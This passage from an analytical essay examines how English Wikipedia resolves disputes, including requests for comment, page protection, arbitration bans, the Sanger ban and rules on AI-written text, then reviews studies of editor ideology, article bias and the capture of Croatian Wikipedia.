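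The true share of unsettled disputes is probably a little under a third. The researchers read 40 requests that had no formal decision and found that the participants had plainly agreed in four. In two of those four, everyone seems to have just left, so the data counted settled disputes as abandoned. Requests for comment are also the harder disputes, because editors are supposed to try the talk page first. Nobody seems to have counted how many disputes end on the talk page, though that would be a better guide to how Wikipedia usually works.

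Requests that did get a formal decision took 45.6 days on average. For the last 16.7 of those days, discussion had stopped and participants were waiting for someone to read the arguments and write a verdict. In MIT CSAIL's *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, Zhang points out that editors may hold off editing in the meantime.

Ana's request about the dam drew slightly more people than the average of about twelve. On these figures, there was still about a one-in-three chance that nobody would decide it, and Ben would then have won by default.

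### Why nobody closes them

In 14 of the 40 requests that the researchers read, somebody complained about the editor who had opened the request, for example because the question was vague or loaded. In four requests, participants bickered at such length that newcomers could hardly follow the discussion.

The other reasons concern the people who write the decisions, whom Wikipedians call closers. The researchers interviewed ten of the busiest. Six mentioned subjects they didn't know enough about, and six mentioned discussions too complicated to understand. Others avoided the angriest arguments. One would decide that a policy debate with 300 comments needed "one of Wikipedia's big names to close". Another had settled a dispute between members of two large factions, and opponents held it against the closer, who later sought a role on the site.

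Closing a request is unpaid work that often draws complaints, and a hard case can take several hours spread over days. In seven years, 759 editors closed at least one request. Of these, 57% closed exactly one, while a single account closed 352. The procedure's main weakness is that closers have the most reason to avoid the disputes that most need an outside decision.

The procedure is better at finding outside opinions. On average, 56.5% of the participants in a request had never edited the relevant talk page before.

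It is harder to tell whether the losing editors accept the result. Zhang found a list of 80 decisions that editors had formally challenged, about 2% of all formal decisions in the data. Reviewers upheld 40% of them, and 25% ended up withdrawn or overturned. Two editors kept the list by hand, so it probably misses some challenges. The low rate of challenges may mean that most losing editors thought the decisions were fair, or that they gave up. Steinsson's history of the pro-fringe camp suggests that some gave up, since many of its members left the site.

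Nobody appears to have repeated the study on requests opened after 2017. The closest study is *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023), which looked at disagreements on Wikidata, a database that volunteers run alongside Wikipedia. In a small sample, editors reached agreement in 38% of cases and postponed the matter in 48%. The sites work differently, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that volunteers often leave disputes unresolved when they have to decide them.

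### Locking the page

A request for comment only helps while editors are still discussing the dispute. When they are overwriting each other's text, an administrator can protect the page, which limits who may edit it. Semi-protection blocks accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits. Extended confirmed protection requires 30 days and 500 edits, and full protection allows only administrators to edit. Protection doesn't decide who is right, and the version in place when the page was protected stays up.

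Administrators keep less than 1% of English Wikipedia's pages protected at any given time, but those pages are widely read. *Protection from Evil and Good* (Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that protected articles drew about 15% of all views in 2022, and 56% of views of each day's thousand most-read articles. Most temporary protections last a week or less.

One study compared 24,154 articles that administrators locked with similar articles for which they had declined a request for protection. It matched each pair on topic, length, quality and amount of previous fighting, then followed them for 13 weeks. Good articles held their quality under protection, while good articles without it got slightly worse. Poor articles improved less when they were locked, presumably because the lock kept out people who would have fixed them.

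After twelve weeks, articles that had been locked for a week or more scored only about 2% of a standard deviation higher on quality, where a standard deviation is a measure of how much articles normally differ. The gain was closer to 6% for the best quarter of articles, but the paper's reported significance level means this could be chance. The quality score comes from a program that counts features such as sections and references. It doesn't measure accuracy or fairness, so an article could keep a perfect score throughout the lock while giving the wrong death toll.

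Locking pages doesn't seem to end many disputes either. *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015) tracked how articles moved between periods of conflict and cooperation, and found that page protection could reliably explain at most about 11% of the shifts.

### Special rules for contentious topics

On a few subjects, which Wikipedians call contentious topics, the Arbitration Committee has given administrators standing powers to act against disruptive editors, and other administrators cannot easily reverse those actions. Eastern Europe has been a contentious topic since 2007, so the rules were already in place when an editor created the article "Russian invasion of Ukraine" on 24 February 2022. According to *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), someone asked to limit editing to accounts with at least 500 edits, and got the limit within about twelve hours.

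The limit applies to discussion as well as editing. On the war in Ukraine, an editor below the threshold may request a change on the talk page but may not join a discussion about disputed content. For example, a woman in Kharkiv who opened an account after a missile hit her street could point out a mistake but could not reply if another editor said she was wrong.

There is a reasonable case for the edit threshold. Someone who runs a dozen false accounts would have to make 6,000 edits to get them all past it, and the editors in the study relied on protection, along with talk-page moderation and source rules, to keep the war articles in order. The drawback is that the argument stays among people who were already there. Steinsson's evidence suggests that editors who are already ahead in a topic tend to stay ahead, and a high threshold makes it harder for newcomers to change that.

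### The Israel-Palestine case

Wikipedia has applied the 500-edit rule to the Arab-Israeli conflict for years, but disputes have continued. For about six months in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *'Edit Wars' on Middle East page raise tensions on Wikipedia*, Wikipedia carried two radically different accounts of the same deadly battle. The dispute reached the Arbitration Committee in a case called Palestine-Israel articles 5, and the number suggests that earlier cases had not settled the disputes on this topic.

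The committee closed the case on 23 January 2025. It barred eight editors from the topic indefinitely, with a right of appeal after a year. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025) counts six of them as anti-Israel and two as pro-Israel. Bri (2025), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*, reports that arbitrators voted 8 to 6 against banning one of the two pro-Israel editors from editing Wikipedia entirely. They instead imposed a suspended ban that they could activate quickly if he caused more trouble.

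The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* lists findings about the editors' behaviour: repeated reversals, personal insults, closing a debate single-handedly to fix a result, and misrepresenting sources.

The committee also created a new sanction, the balanced editing restriction. An editor under it may devote no more than a third of their edits over any 30 days to the Israel-Palestine conflict, counting edits to articles, drafts and their talk pages. Tamzin Hadasa Kelly, an administrator who helped to write the restriction, told the Jewish Journal that it could be imposed without "having to get into the person's motives". That helps when nobody can prove why a person edits. One arbitrator expected the restriction to be either forgotten or "a complete quagmire" within two years.

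Arbitrators rejected the one proposal that dealt directly with wording. It would have kept words such as "massacre" and "genocide" out of the titles of articles on violent episodes in the conflict unless editors had reached a consensus to use them, and would have let administrators substitute plainer words such as "attack". One editor called it the only meaningful change proposed. By adopting it, the committee would have become an elected panel choosing words for an encyclopedia, a role it exists partly to avoid. So the title "Gaza genocide" stood, and by November of that year Jimmy Wales was arguing with other editors about the article's first sentence.

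Conduct cannot be fully separated from content. The committee's findings of disruption included non-neutral editing, and establishing that someone edits non-neutrally, or misrepresents a source, requires looking at what the person wrote. Kelly made the same point with a simpler example. An administrator who blocks a user for adding disinformation has made a decision about both conduct and content.

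### What changed after the case

The committee continued to ban editors. By March 2025, at least 14 editors could no longer work on the topic, according to The Spokesman-Review. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) describes how the committee banned two more from the whole site in April, after reviewing a 244-page dossier on a chat channel of the group Tech for Palestine. In January 2026 the committee voted 7 to 5 to ban one of the original eight from Wikipedia for repeatedly breaking his topic ban. That April it voted 12 to 0 to ban another editor, who had made more than 64,000 edits, JNS reported.

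Unlike many online forums, the committee can enforce its rulings. Kelly thought this was its main use, because a single administrator hesitates to sanction popular editors, who have friends and a long record, while a panel can do it by decree. Kelly also hoped that experienced editors who had been afraid of the topic would return to it. Nobody seems to have checked whether they did, or whether the articles improved.

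Most of what the banned editors wrote stayed on Wikipedia. In October 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, a campaign group whose reliability rating Wikipedia's editors had lowered in 2024, published *Damage Done*, a report complaining that nobody had reviewed that text. The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* gives the headline figure, that 91% of one permanently banned editor's changes were still in place.

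The League is a party to the dispute, and the figure covers only one editor. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of an ordinary experienced editor's changes survive, since much of any editor's work is on dates, links and references that nobody wants to undo. But the complaint does identify a consequence of judging only conduct. If the committee finds that an editor misrepresented sources, readers would want someone to check that editor's sentences, and the committee leaves this to any volunteers who choose to do it.

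### The ban on Larry Sanger

The community banned Larry Sanger indefinitely without his case going to the Arbitration Committee. He had asked for approval of his WikiProject Intellectual Diversity on a Friday in June 2026, and the ban was in place by Monday.

He was accused of canvassing, which means inviting people likely to take his side. Other editors cited both the posts to his followers and an Indian podcast on which he told people who see an anti-Hindu bias on Wikipedia to join the site and his project and "learn how to play the game". A member of the Arbitration Committee closed the discussion against him.

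Britta Gustafson explains Wikipedia's rule against canvassing in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). Invitations posted on the site are open to everyone and leave a public record, so other editors can see who came and what they usually edit. When someone invites his own followers instead, he picks the participants in advance, and other editors can't see him do it. If this were allowed, whoever had the largest following would win Wikipedia's arguments.

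Sanger denies all the accusations. He told Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting 'anti-bias initiative'*, that he had recruited people for a project, which the policy permits, and had told his followers about a discussion but had not asked them to take his side. He responded to the editors who feared exposure by saying that senior Wikipedians should have to disclose their names but that nobody should expose an editor. He called it absurd to claim that his reforms were not an attempt to improve Wikipedia.

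He objected most to the procedure, which he called a "kangaroo court". There were no formal charges and no designated prosecutor, and nothing separated the people who accused him from the people who judged him.

His answer on canvassing is weak. He may well have worded his posts neutrally, but he sent them to people who follow him largely because they agree with him about Wikipedia, and the rule is about the choice of audience. The finding that he was not there to build an encyclopedia is more doubtful. Someone who spends all his time trying to change the rules may sincerely think that doing so will improve the articles, and the charge is loose enough that it could fit many reformers.

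Sanger has the facts mostly right about due process in his ban. Anyone can join a ban discussion, so the judges are whoever happens to read the noticeboard while it is open. Some of them may have been editors who would have lost their anonymity under his proposals. The discussion was also closed early, after which the ban briefly lapsed. Gustafson argues that Wikipedia is a volunteer project and "not an adjudicatory body". That is a good reason to decide an article's wording informally, but a weaker reason to expel someone that way, especially when the site has an elected committee that votes on each remedy and publishes the count. A slower hearing would probably have reached the same result, but it would have given Sanger less to complain about and made the ban easier to defend to people who suspect that Wikipedia shuts out its critics.

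### Nearly three years to write a rule on AI text

Editors also use requests for comment to make rules for the whole site. Willemien Froneman, writing in AI & Society, followed English Wikipedia's discussions of AI-written text from 2022 to 2025. Editors widely agreed that such text was a serious threat to the encyclopedia, yet two proposals for a comprehensive policy failed to win consensus.

Froneman calls this the comprehensiveness trap. A policy that tries to cover everything gives everyone something to object to. If 90% of editors support each clause of a ten-clause proposal and their objections are unrelated, only about 35% will accept all ten (0.9¹⁰), even though any single clause would pass easily. The effect is weaker in practice because editors sometimes accept a clause they dislike for the sake of the rest, but it can still defeat a policy whose clauses are all popular.

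The two rules that did pass by 2025 were short. One lets an administrator quickly delete an AI-generated page that nobody has reviewed. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes someone explaining that fast production of bogus text is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly". The other rule, a single sentence, tells editors not to generate new articles from scratch with a language model. Editors could vote for both without agreeing on whether it was acceptable to use AI to translate or to polish a paragraph.

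On 20 March 2026 Wikipedia's editors went further and barred the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text, in old articles as well as new ones. Gadget Review's *Wikipedia Editors Fire Back at AI Slop with AI-Generated Content Ban* gives the vote as 44 to 2, and Quartz as 40 to 2. The two exceptions let editors use AI to copy-edit their own writing, provided the AI adds no content, and to translate from a language they know well enough to check the result.

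This rule may still fit Froneman's theory, even though it covers much more than the earlier sentence, because it is short and built on something editors had already accepted. Many had regarded the earlier guideline as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). The problem had also grown. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* described more and more reports to administrators about AI text, and editors "being overwhelmed". Early that March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles by itself. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new rule, worried that an AI agent could do this around the clock. The large majority could have come from going in small steps or from mounting damage, and we can't tell which from a single case.

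Either way, the process was slow. The Dutch Wikipedian Lodewijk argues in The Signpost that Wikimedia's communities have added their own formal and informal thresholds to the usual difficulty of changing an organisation. The delay does little harm for most rules, but during these three years no specific rule stopped people from pasting chatbot text into articles. The ordinary rules on sources still applied.

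A vote of 44 to 2 also means that only 46 people took part, a tiny fraction of the site's active editors. German Wikipedia settled the same question a month earlier by formal vote. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports 208 votes for and 108 against a ban that extends to discussion pages. The English result looks far more united, but nearly seven times as many people took part in the German vote. English Wikipedians may really have agreed, or those who disagreed may not have noticed the discussion, or may have seen which way it was going and stayed out.

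Someone then has to decide whether AI wrote a given paragraph. The English guideline warns that some people naturally write like a chatbot, and that style alone is not enough to act on. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) found that editors are giving shorter reasons when they flag a text as AI-written. Editors who once wrote that a text had AI-looking vocabulary now often write just "vocabulary" or "structure", and the share of such bare words has been rising by about 3.8 percentage points a month. Some reasons consist only of a link to the noticeboard where editors discuss AI text.

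Experienced editors understand these tags because they share the background. But a newcomer may have written the whole tagged article, and the word "structure" gives them almost nothing to respond to. The neutrality rule became a matter for regulars in much the same way.

### Korean Wikipedia adopts an AI tool

Korean Wikipedia has too few volunteers and relies on translation to fill its gaps. In spring 2025 one of its editors, with support from the local association Wikimedia Korea, released WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English articles while keeping their links, citations and formatting. It can also draft a short new article from sources it finds through Google. A person checks the text before publishing it.

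Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, studied the first ten months of an AI tool's use on Korean Wikipedia. Only 55 editors used it, most of them experienced. They produced 11.1% of the new articles in that time and 27.0% of all the added text. The articles were longer than others and were viewed more often.

Korean editors using WikiVault were soon producing text faster than the community could review it, so editors organised review drives and eventually limited how much anyone could use the tool. English editors had feared this kind of flood of text, and it came even though the people using the tool were skilled and meant well. But the Korean community could track it, because the software tags every WikiVault edit in the article's history. Anyone could count the edits, find the articles that needed checking, and use the figures to argue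 about limits, whereas English editors mostly have to guess from the prose which edits were made with such a tool.

Song and colleagues attribute the outcome to three conditions: the tool had legitimacy because it came from within the community, its use was limited, and it was legible, meaning that people could see where it had been used. Some caution is warranted because the ten people they interviewed had all used the tool, and one of the researchers is a member of Wikimedia Korea, which supported its development. The counts of articles and text come from the site's own logs and don't depend on the interviews.

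The Korean experience does not prove the English ban wrong. English Wikipedia has little need to import articles in bulk. Its problem was strangers pasting in text from general chatbots, while Korea's 55 users were mostly people the community already knew. On either site, a tag works only if people use the tool that applies it, and someone who wants to hide their use of AI will open ChatGPT in another window.

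The tool also brought in English Wikipedia's editorial choices about what to include and how to describe it. Korean editors noticed this, changed some of what they imported, and put more of their own effort into Korean subjects that no English article covers. But 55 people translating this much text cannot reconsider every question that English editors have settled or abandoned. If one of them had translated the article on Ana's dam while it still gave 41 deaths, Korean readers would have seen that figure too, even though nobody had debated it on Korean Wikipedia.

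## Does it matter who the editors are?

Just 55 people using a translation tool brought many of English Wikipedia's choices into Korean Wikipedia. English Wikipedia has far more editors, but they are self-selected and mostly men. Critics such as Larry Sanger think the editors' outlook determines what the articles contain. Volunteers reply that the published sources determine it.

To find out who is right, a researcher would have to measure both who wrote an article and how far it leans. Editors use pseudonyms and seldom state their politics, and nobody has a perfectly neutral article to compare the others with. Most researchers have measured one and had to guess at the other.

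### Partisan phrases in Wikipedia and Britannica

Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, lacked a neutral article as a benchmark, so they compared Wikipedia with an expert-written encyclopedia. They collected articles from both sites on one day in June 2012 and found 3,918 matching pairs on subjects in American politics.

They borrowed their measure from the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who had devised it for newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro found 1,000 phrases in the 2005 record of Congress that one party used much more than the other. Republicans said "death tax", for example, where Democrats said "estate tax". A program looks for these phrases in an article and gives it a score that is negative if the wording resembles the Democrats', positive if it resembles the Republicans', and zero if the article contains none of the phrases.

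This score is the article's slant, the direction in which it leans. Its bias is the size of the lean, regardless of direction. If one article scores −0.3 and another +0.3, their average slant is zero but their average bias is 0.3. Someone who calls Wikipedia left-wing is talking about slant. If Wikipedia were full of one-sided articles whose slants cancelled out, it would have no slant overall, but most of its readers would still be reading one-sided articles.

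| Average per article | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Slant | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Bias | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Partisan phrases | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Length in words | 4,113 | 1,778 |
| Bias per 1,000 words | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Both encyclopedias leaned slightly Democratic, Wikipedia a little more so, on a scale where the most extreme articles scored about 0.6 in either direction. Wikipedia was more Democratic than Britannica on government, civil rights and education. It was slightly more Republican on immigration, and the difference on most other topics was too small to be reliable. The gap in bias was larger and appeared on nearly every topic.

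Much of that gap comes from article length. A short article has fewer chances to use a partisan phrase, and about two-thirds of Britannica's articles contained none, so they scored zero. When Greenstein and Zhu adjusted for length, the gap in slant shrank from 0.036 to 0.013 and the gap in bias from 0.074 to 0.023. Per word, Wikipedia was less biased than Britannica. Which comparison matters depends on how people read. Someone who finishes the whole article encounters more partisan language on Wikipedia, while someone who reads one paragraph, or an AI service that fetches one passage, probably encounters less.

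Heavily revised articles were closer to neutral. Doubling the revisions was associated with a fall in bias of about 0.01, while doubling the length was associated with a rise of about 0.02. At that rate, closing the gap that remains after adjusting for length would take two or three more doublings of revisions, and the average article in the sample already had 1,924 revisions from 839 people. Only a few famous articles get that much attention, and they ended up about as neutral as Britannica's.

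Some phrases on the list, such as "Saddam Hussein", have no partisan alternative, though the results held when the researchers kept only the 638 that do. Counting phrases also can't detect false statements or missing arguments, and it treats the midpoint between two American parties in 2005 as neutral. The articles date from 2012, five years before editors began to deprecate newspapers, so the comparison cannot settle complaints about Wikipedia today.

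It also shows how many people worked on an article but not who they were. The 839 contributors may have included both Democrats and Republicans whose corrections cancelled out, or they may all have been centrists.

### New articles changed the average more than revision did

Greenstein and Zhu's earlier study, *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, followed 70,668 political articles over ten years and found a much stronger lean at the start. The average slant was −0.53 in 2002, −0.18 in 2003 and −0.07 by 2010. Most of this change did not come from editors gradually correcting the early articles.

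Articles from 2002 began at an average of −0.53 and still averaged −0.29 eight years later. Articles from 2004 onwards began between −0.03 and −0.05 and stayed about there. The overall average moved because newer articles came to outnumber the older ones. About two-thirds of the articles that started out strongly Democratic were still strongly Democratic in their last version, and only 27 of the 70,668 articles went from one extreme to the other.

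A reader who opens an old, neglected article therefore gets little benefit from Wikipedia's improved average. Greenstein and Zhu also point out that cause and effect could run in either direction. Attention may make articles more neutral, or slanted articles may attract less attention.

In Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Greenstein offered some guesses about why the early articles leaned so far. College students with fast campus connections were online more than other people in 2002 and 2003, and they had obvious biases. Or a group of opinionated Democrats may have joined early because they liked open systems, perhaps by luck. Under either guess, the slant would come from who the editors were. This is the most plausible case of such an effect in his data, but he had no information about the early editors, so he couldn't test it.

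*Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators* (Greenstein, Gu and Zhu, 2016) comes closer, because it scores the editors too. It gives each of 2.9 million contributors a slant score, based on whether their changes moved articles towards Democratic or Republican wording on average. Slanted contributors were 8% more likely to edit an article with the opposite slant than one that shared theirs. Their edits also became less extreme over time, and the change was largest among people who had worked on the most biased articles. So Wikipedia's editors do not seem to have split into camps that each keep to their own articles.

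I would trust that conclusion more if the two scores were independent. Suppose an editor with no party loyalties replaces "death tax" with "estate tax", the tax's legal name, in an article that leans Republican. The change moves the article towards Democratic wording, so she looks like a Democrat who chose to edit an article with the opposite slant. Some of the edits that seem to bring opponents together may be routine corrections like hers.

 

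### Mixed teams and better-rated articles

The best-known evidence that the mix of editors matters comes from *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019). Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues scored the politics of about 605,000 editors and looked at about 230,000 articles they had written together on politics, social issues and science.

Shi and colleagues inferred an editor's alignment from how much text the editor had added to articles in Wikipedia's categories for American conservatism and American liberalism. The score runs from −1 for someone who writes only in the liberal category to +1 for someone who writes only in the conservative one. An editor who put 9,000 characters into conservative articles and 1,000 into liberal ones would score roughly +0.8. The formula pulls the scores of people who have written very little towards zero, so an editor who has only fixed one typo on Ronald Reagan's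 page would score close to zero.

They then measured the polarization of each article's team as the variance of its members' scores, which is the average squared distance from the team's mean. Four editors who all score +0.8 have a variance of zero, while a team with two at +0.8 and two at −0.8 has a variance of 0.64. A team can be polarized in this sense without its members being hostile to each other.

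The weak point is inferring editors' beliefs from the subjects they edit. A liberal who mostly adds criticism to the article on Rush Limbaugh, the conservative radio host, counts as a conservative. The researchers knew this and checked their scores against two surveys. The first went to 500 editors and got 118 replies, but more than half came from outside the United States and only 28 were usable. Among those 28, the correlation between the inferred score and the stated party was 0.35. The second survey, which asked about ideology, gave a correlation of 0.25 among 41 people.

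A correlation of 0.35 means that the score accounts for about 12% of the variation in stated party. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the score would tell them apart correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation is also uncertain. The published paper reports p = 0.035 from a one-tailed significance test, which counts only chance results in the predicted direction. The 2017 preprint by Shi and colleagues also gives the two-tailed figure, 0.071, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. According to the preprint, only one of the 27 editors contacted with moderately conservative scores replied.

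### How large is an odds ratio of 18.6?

Polarized teams had better-rated articles. For political articles, a one-unit rise in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by 18.57 (18.88 in the paper's table). If an article had an even chance of reaching the higher class, that increase would raise its chance to about 95%.

No real team could make most of that jump, though. On a scale from −1 to +1, a variance of 1 requires half the team at each extreme. The paper's supplement lists polarization as plain variance, with an average of 0.074, a standard deviation of 0.048 and a maximum of 0.822, and mentions no rescaling before the main analysis. So the 18.57 almost certainly refers to a full unit of variance, about twenty standard deviations.

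A more realistic step is 0.04, the variance the researchers report across all editors of political articles. The odds then change by a factor of

18.57^0.04 ≈ 1.12

which is a rise of 12%. An article with an even chance of the higher rating would now have a chance of about 53%. Going from the average political stub, the lowest class, where polarization is 0.042, to the average featured article, the highest, where it is 0.102, gives a rise of about 19%. For articles on social issues and science, the same step of 0.04 raises the odds by only about 3%.

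These effects are small but still worth having if they are real. But the outcome is a quality rating from a program that Wikimedia's researchers trained on editors' grades. It picks the same class as the editors 62.9% of the time and comes within one class 90.7% of the time. TeBlunthuis (2021), in *Measuring Wikipedia Article Quality in One Dimension*, notes that such ratings are ordered labels, which are awkward to use in statistics. The main analysis handles this by using only the order of the classes.

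The harder problem is that the program does not rate neutrality, and neither does the quality score in the study of locked pages. So the result does not show that mixed teams write more neutral articles, although people often cite it as if it did.

The study also does not show that the mix of liberal and conservative editors caused the better grades. Editors choose what to work on, and subjects that attract both liberals and conservatives may also have excellent sources. The researchers adjusted for article length, the number of edits and editors, the editors' experience and whether administrators had ever protected the page. They still acknowledge that people willing to work with opponents may differ from people who are not, and that randomly assigned mixed teams might do no better than others.

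Evidence from the talk pages makes a causal effect more believable. Polarized teams argued more, but about fewer subjects. They were less abusive and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. After an intense conflict over a page about homosexuality, one editor admitted that "the article is in a better state" as a result. Editors who were alone against a like-minded group fared worse, and those conflicts often ended in bans. This fits Steinsson's account of how the losing side left. A single dissenter probably doesn't get the benefits of a mixed team and may not stay long.

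### Are articles kinder to the left?

David Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, comes closer to what critics complain about by measuring whether Wikipedia describes people on the right less favourably. Rozado took 1,628 politically aligned terms, mostly names of politicians, judges, journalists and news organisations, and drew most of them from existing lists to avoid choosing cases that suited him. He sampled up to 200 paragraphs mentioning each term from a 2022 copy of English Wikipedia, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judge whether each paragraph treated the term positively, neutrally or negatively.

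On average, the paragraphs were more positive about left-leaning American presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists than about right-leaning ones. The same held for news organisations and Western prime ministers. Rozado calls the tendency mild to moderate. He found no meaningful difference for British members of Parliament or American think tanks.

He considers one objection himself, that right-wing figures may express more anger and Wikipedia just reports what they said. He answers that researchers dispute whether conservatives are more prone to negative emotion, and that he told the model to judge how the text treated the person, even where it quoted the person saying something negative. His answer is reasonable, but a bigger objection remains.

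Rozado did not check whether reliable sources were just as negative about the same people, so his evidence does not fully support his conclusion that Wikipedia falls short of its neutrality policy. He could get a partial baseline by running the same test on Britannica, which Greenstein and Zhu used for comparison when they studied phrases.

Rozado's use of GPT-3.5 to rate the paragraphs is also a problem. He argues that OpenAI's models associate left-leaning names with positive words, much as Wikipedia does. If so, GPT-3.5 may have rated a dry paragraph about a Republican senator more negatively because of the name in it. He has published his paragraphs, so someone could replace the names with neutral labels and run the ratings again.

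Rozado compared the associations in Wikipedia's text with those in OpenAI's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how a model relates words, and found a mild to moderate correlation. Wikipedia is a likely cause because OpenAI has trained on it, but he accepts that something else could have influenced both, and newspapers are an obvious candidate. He also notes that models show strong political preferences on questionnaires only after their later training. If he is right, the left slant that the Washington Post found in ChatGPT may come more from OpenAI's graders and rules than from Wikipedia's editors.

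Rozado collected no information about the editors, so even if his method withstood every objection, he would have shown that the articles lean but not why.

### A tenth of the editors, two-thirds of the edits

There are an average of 839 contributors per article, but most of them do very little. Greenstein and Zhu cite a study of the article on the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, in which a tenth of the contributors wrote more than 60% of the content and 69% contributed only once or twice.

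Agarwal, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Wikipedia and Westminster*, found something similar on the pages of the 650 British MPs elected in 2017. About 42,000 editors had worked on these pages. The 4,200 or so who had edited at least three MPs' pages made 67% of all the edits. (The paper puts this group at 7% of editors, but its own counts give 10%.)

These regulars tended to specialise by party. When Agarwal and colleagues linked editors who had worked on the same pages, the network divided into eight clusters, largely along party lines. This doesn't show what the specialists believe, because both admirers and opponents of Labour might spend years editing pages about Labour MPs. The researchers did not test whether the pages were neutral.

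Among the cited news sites with a known political lean, the researchers found that about 70% were left-leaning on the typical Labour MP's page and 40% on the typical Conservative's. Experienced editors gave them an explanation other than editors choosing friendly newspapers. They said Labour candidates tend to be less well known before they are elected, so only the left-wing press covers them.

Some editors have a stake in the result. Of the edits by people without accounts, which Wikipedia records by internet address, 84% came from the United Kingdom, with the largest cluster from the area around Parliament. The researchers take this as a sign that MPs' staff were editing the pages.

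The concentration of editing among a few people also complicates the research on mixed teams. Shi and colleagues measured how much scores varied across a team's members, counting each member equally, so their measure can misrepresent who wrote the article. If two liberals wrote nearly all of it and a dozen conservatives each changed one sentence, the team would still look mixed.

### Sex, nationality and what gets covered

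An editor's background may matter most before any dispute starts, when editors choose what to write about. Greenstein and Zhu note that Wikipedia covers knowledge traditionally associated with women in less depth than knowledge traditionally associated with men. Mostly male volunteers writing about what interests them could easily produce this gap.

The sources could also produce the imbalance. Historians and newspapers wrote much less about women for a long time, and Wikipedia's ban on original research prevents editors from filling the gaps themselves. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing subjects with equally good sources, or by checking whether coverage improves when more women edit a topic. The imbalance in the articles is established, but without such a test, the editors' sex is only a likely part of the reason.

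Nationality is similar. In the second survey by Shi and colleagues, which went to people who had recently edited the political articles, 59 of the 100 who replied lived outside the United States. The researchers left those 59 out of the check on alignment because foreign parties fit the American scale badly. That was sensible, but it means the check doesn't cover what may be a majority of the people writing these articles. If many of them come from countries where the political middle is to the left of America's, Wikipedia could look Democratic to Americans even if no editor was trying to help the Democrats, though none of these studies tested this.

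Editors from elsewhere may also not know what is missing. If nobody who grew up near Ana's dam had joined, the article would give 41, with a reliable source, and the talk page would be empty, because even editors who follow every rule cannot weigh a book that none of them has heard of.

### How much the editors explain

| Researchers | What they knew about the editors | What they measured in the articles |
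|---|---|---|
| Greenstein and Zhu | How many there were and how often they edited | Partisan phrases |
| Greenstein and colleagues | Which way their changes moved articles | Partisan phrases |
| Shi and colleagues | Which political articles they wrote for | Machine rating of quality |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Which party's MPs they wrote about | Political lean of cited news sites |
| Rozado | Nothing | Machine rating of sentiment |

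Only one of these teams measured the lean of both editors and articles, and it inferred the editors' lean from their changes to the articles. These studies therefore don't establish the popular claim that Wikipedia leans left because its editors do, though it may well be true. American political articles did lean slightly Democratic in 2012. Among the 41 Americans in the second survey, seven called themselves extremely liberal and none extremely conservative, though few conservatives may have replied. But the inferred scores showed left and right wings of about equal size.

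The evidence is stronger for the amount of editing and the mix of editors. Articles with more revisions were less biased, and articles with a wider mix of editors got slightly better ratings. These are also correlations, but they agree with what editors describe and with Steinsson's history. Steinsson followed particular editors over many years, so his history is still the best evidence that a change in who edits can change what Wikipedia's articles contain.

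Researchers could get better evidence from events that suddenly change a group of editors. On one day in January 2025, the Arbitration Committee barred eight people from the Israel-Palestine topic. Researchers could compare the articles those editors had dominated with similar ones they had left alone, before and after the bans. The bans were not random, so this comparison would need care. A larger natural experiment already exists in the Croatian and Serbian Wikipedias, whose editors can read each other's articles and started from the same core rules.

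## How encyclopedias are captured from inside and pressed from outside

The Croatian and Serbian Wikipedias opened in the same month, February 2003, and since 2016 each has reached about four million phones and computers a month. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and used it to promote a far-right version of history. Serbian Wikipedia's editors argued about the same wars, but nobody took it over in those years.

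The Croatian takeover was a case of governance capture, in which a small group seizes a community's offices and rules to control its content. It went further than what Steinsson found on English Wikipedia, where the winning camp still had to argue in front of people it could not expel.

### The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), Kharazian, Starbird and Hill trace the takeover to a gap in leadership. Most of the founding editors drifted away between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a while the new leader was practically the only active bureaucrat, the rank that appoints administrators, so editors became administrators by being on good terms with the leader's circle.

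The group also filled the post of checkuser. Checkusers can see the internet addresses behind accounts, which is how a Wikipedia catches people who run several accounts. The group was running fake accounts itself, partly to rig administrator elections, and it now controlled the people who were supposed to catch it. One of its two checkusers later fabricated data as a defence. The group also moved decisions to private channels on Discord and Telegram, then announced them on the site as if everyone agreed.

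Editors who objected lost their access. One administrator cited the policy against hate speech to block someone who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. Administrators repeatedly deleted another editor's work on gay rights over technicalities of language and style. An editor who had been there since 2005 told Kharazian and colleagues that the administrators behaved "like medieval lords" and that everyone else was a serf. Many people stopped editing.

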